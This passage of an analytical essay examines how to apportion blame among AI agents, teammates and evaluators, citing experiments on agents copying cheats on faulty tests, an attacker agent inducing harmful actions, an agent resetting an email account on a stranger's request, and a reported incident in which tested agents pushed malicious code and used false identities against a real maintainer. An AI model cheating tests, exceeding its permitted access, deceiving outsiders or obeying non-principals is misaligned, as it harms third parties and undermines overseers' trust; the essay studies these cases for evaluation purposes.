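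A better argument for reducing blame depends on how far the agent could reasonably believe it had permission. The grading system, not the teammate, applied the label "accepted". Even without any example, telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and were not told this. A human employee who saw management approve a forbidden shortcut could plausibly claim that the rule no longer applied.

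That excuse explains only part of the behaviour. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents seem to have learned a working method from the example, as well as taking it as permission.

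When an agent cheats after seeing a teammate cheat, a tester can record the second agent's breach in full and separately measure how much the teammate influenced it. The tester can also hold the first agent responsible for making others more likely to cheat. If the tester's own system marked the first agent's cheating as accepted, the tester contributed too. To compare two agents fairly, the tester should show both the same record of teammates' work.

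Teammates can also prevent harm. When one cheater's work appeared in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. An agent that warned its team too late may therefore deserve credit for acting properly, even though the outcome barely changed.

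All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the first cheat was planted in most cases. The results don't show how often a bad example would spread among agents that pay invoices.

### Manipulation and missing tools

A teammate can also directly ask an agent to do something harmful. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms*, replaced one agent in a team with an attacker that tried to get the others to carry out a harmful action. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, contains 188 such actions in four settings. In a travel-planning team, for example, the attacker asks a messaging agent to request someone's credit card details.

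All the tested models regularly carried out harmful actions for the attacker. Telling agents to consider safety did little to prevent this, while monitoring the messages between them worked better.

The attacker intends the harm but needs the messaging agent to carry it out. If the tester divided a fixed amount of fault between them, the attacker's large share would reduce the messaging agent's, as the murderers' share reduced the county's in *Brandon v. County of Richardson*. The tester should instead hold the messaging agent responsible for the full harm if a careful agent would have refused the request.

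A gap in the set-up can contribute to a harm as much as another actor does. In the email incident in *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than the owner asked the agent to delete a message containing a secret. The set-up was incomplete, so the agent had no tool for deleting a single message. It instead took the drastic step of resetting the email account, after that person had approved this twice.

The agent could have removed one message if it had had a deletion tool, or used better judgment and refused or asked its owner. The people who set up the experiment also did not follow the software's security advice, which says that these agents are not meant for use by several people. Replaying the run with a deletion tool would test how much the missing tool mattered, but not whether the agent should have obeyed a stranger.

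### When the evaluator contributed to the harm

In July 2026, such a case arose while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

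Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35.

AISI's report lists several ways in which its own set-up contributed:

- It had given the agents open access to the internet.
- It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.
- It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.
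- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

Open internet access was clearly a but-for cause, since the agents could not have reached outsiders without it. The faulty instructions explain less, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

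AISI and Anthropic both published further accounts in October. AISI (2026) treats the model's failure to respect limits as a contributing cause, alongside the security weaknesses. It argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also describes the open internet access and the disabled safeguards, but its stated aim is to understand what the behaviour reveals about the model's alignment.

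The strongest excuse for the model would be that it thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, but both problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

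These results weaken the excuse considerably, although they don't show what the model believed during the original run. The targets in the recreated scenes were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, a model could avoid responsibility in any test by writing that it was being tested.

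Newer models behaved better in the replays, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as whether the models were better trained or more aware of being tested. If they were more aware, a replay can make a model look more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

In scoring, the tester can hold Mythos 5 fully responsible for its conduct and still hold AISI responsible for failing to contain it. A careful agent with open internet access could have reported that it was stuck, just as Vaid's honest agents reported the faulty test. But 9 runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the safeguards were off and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.
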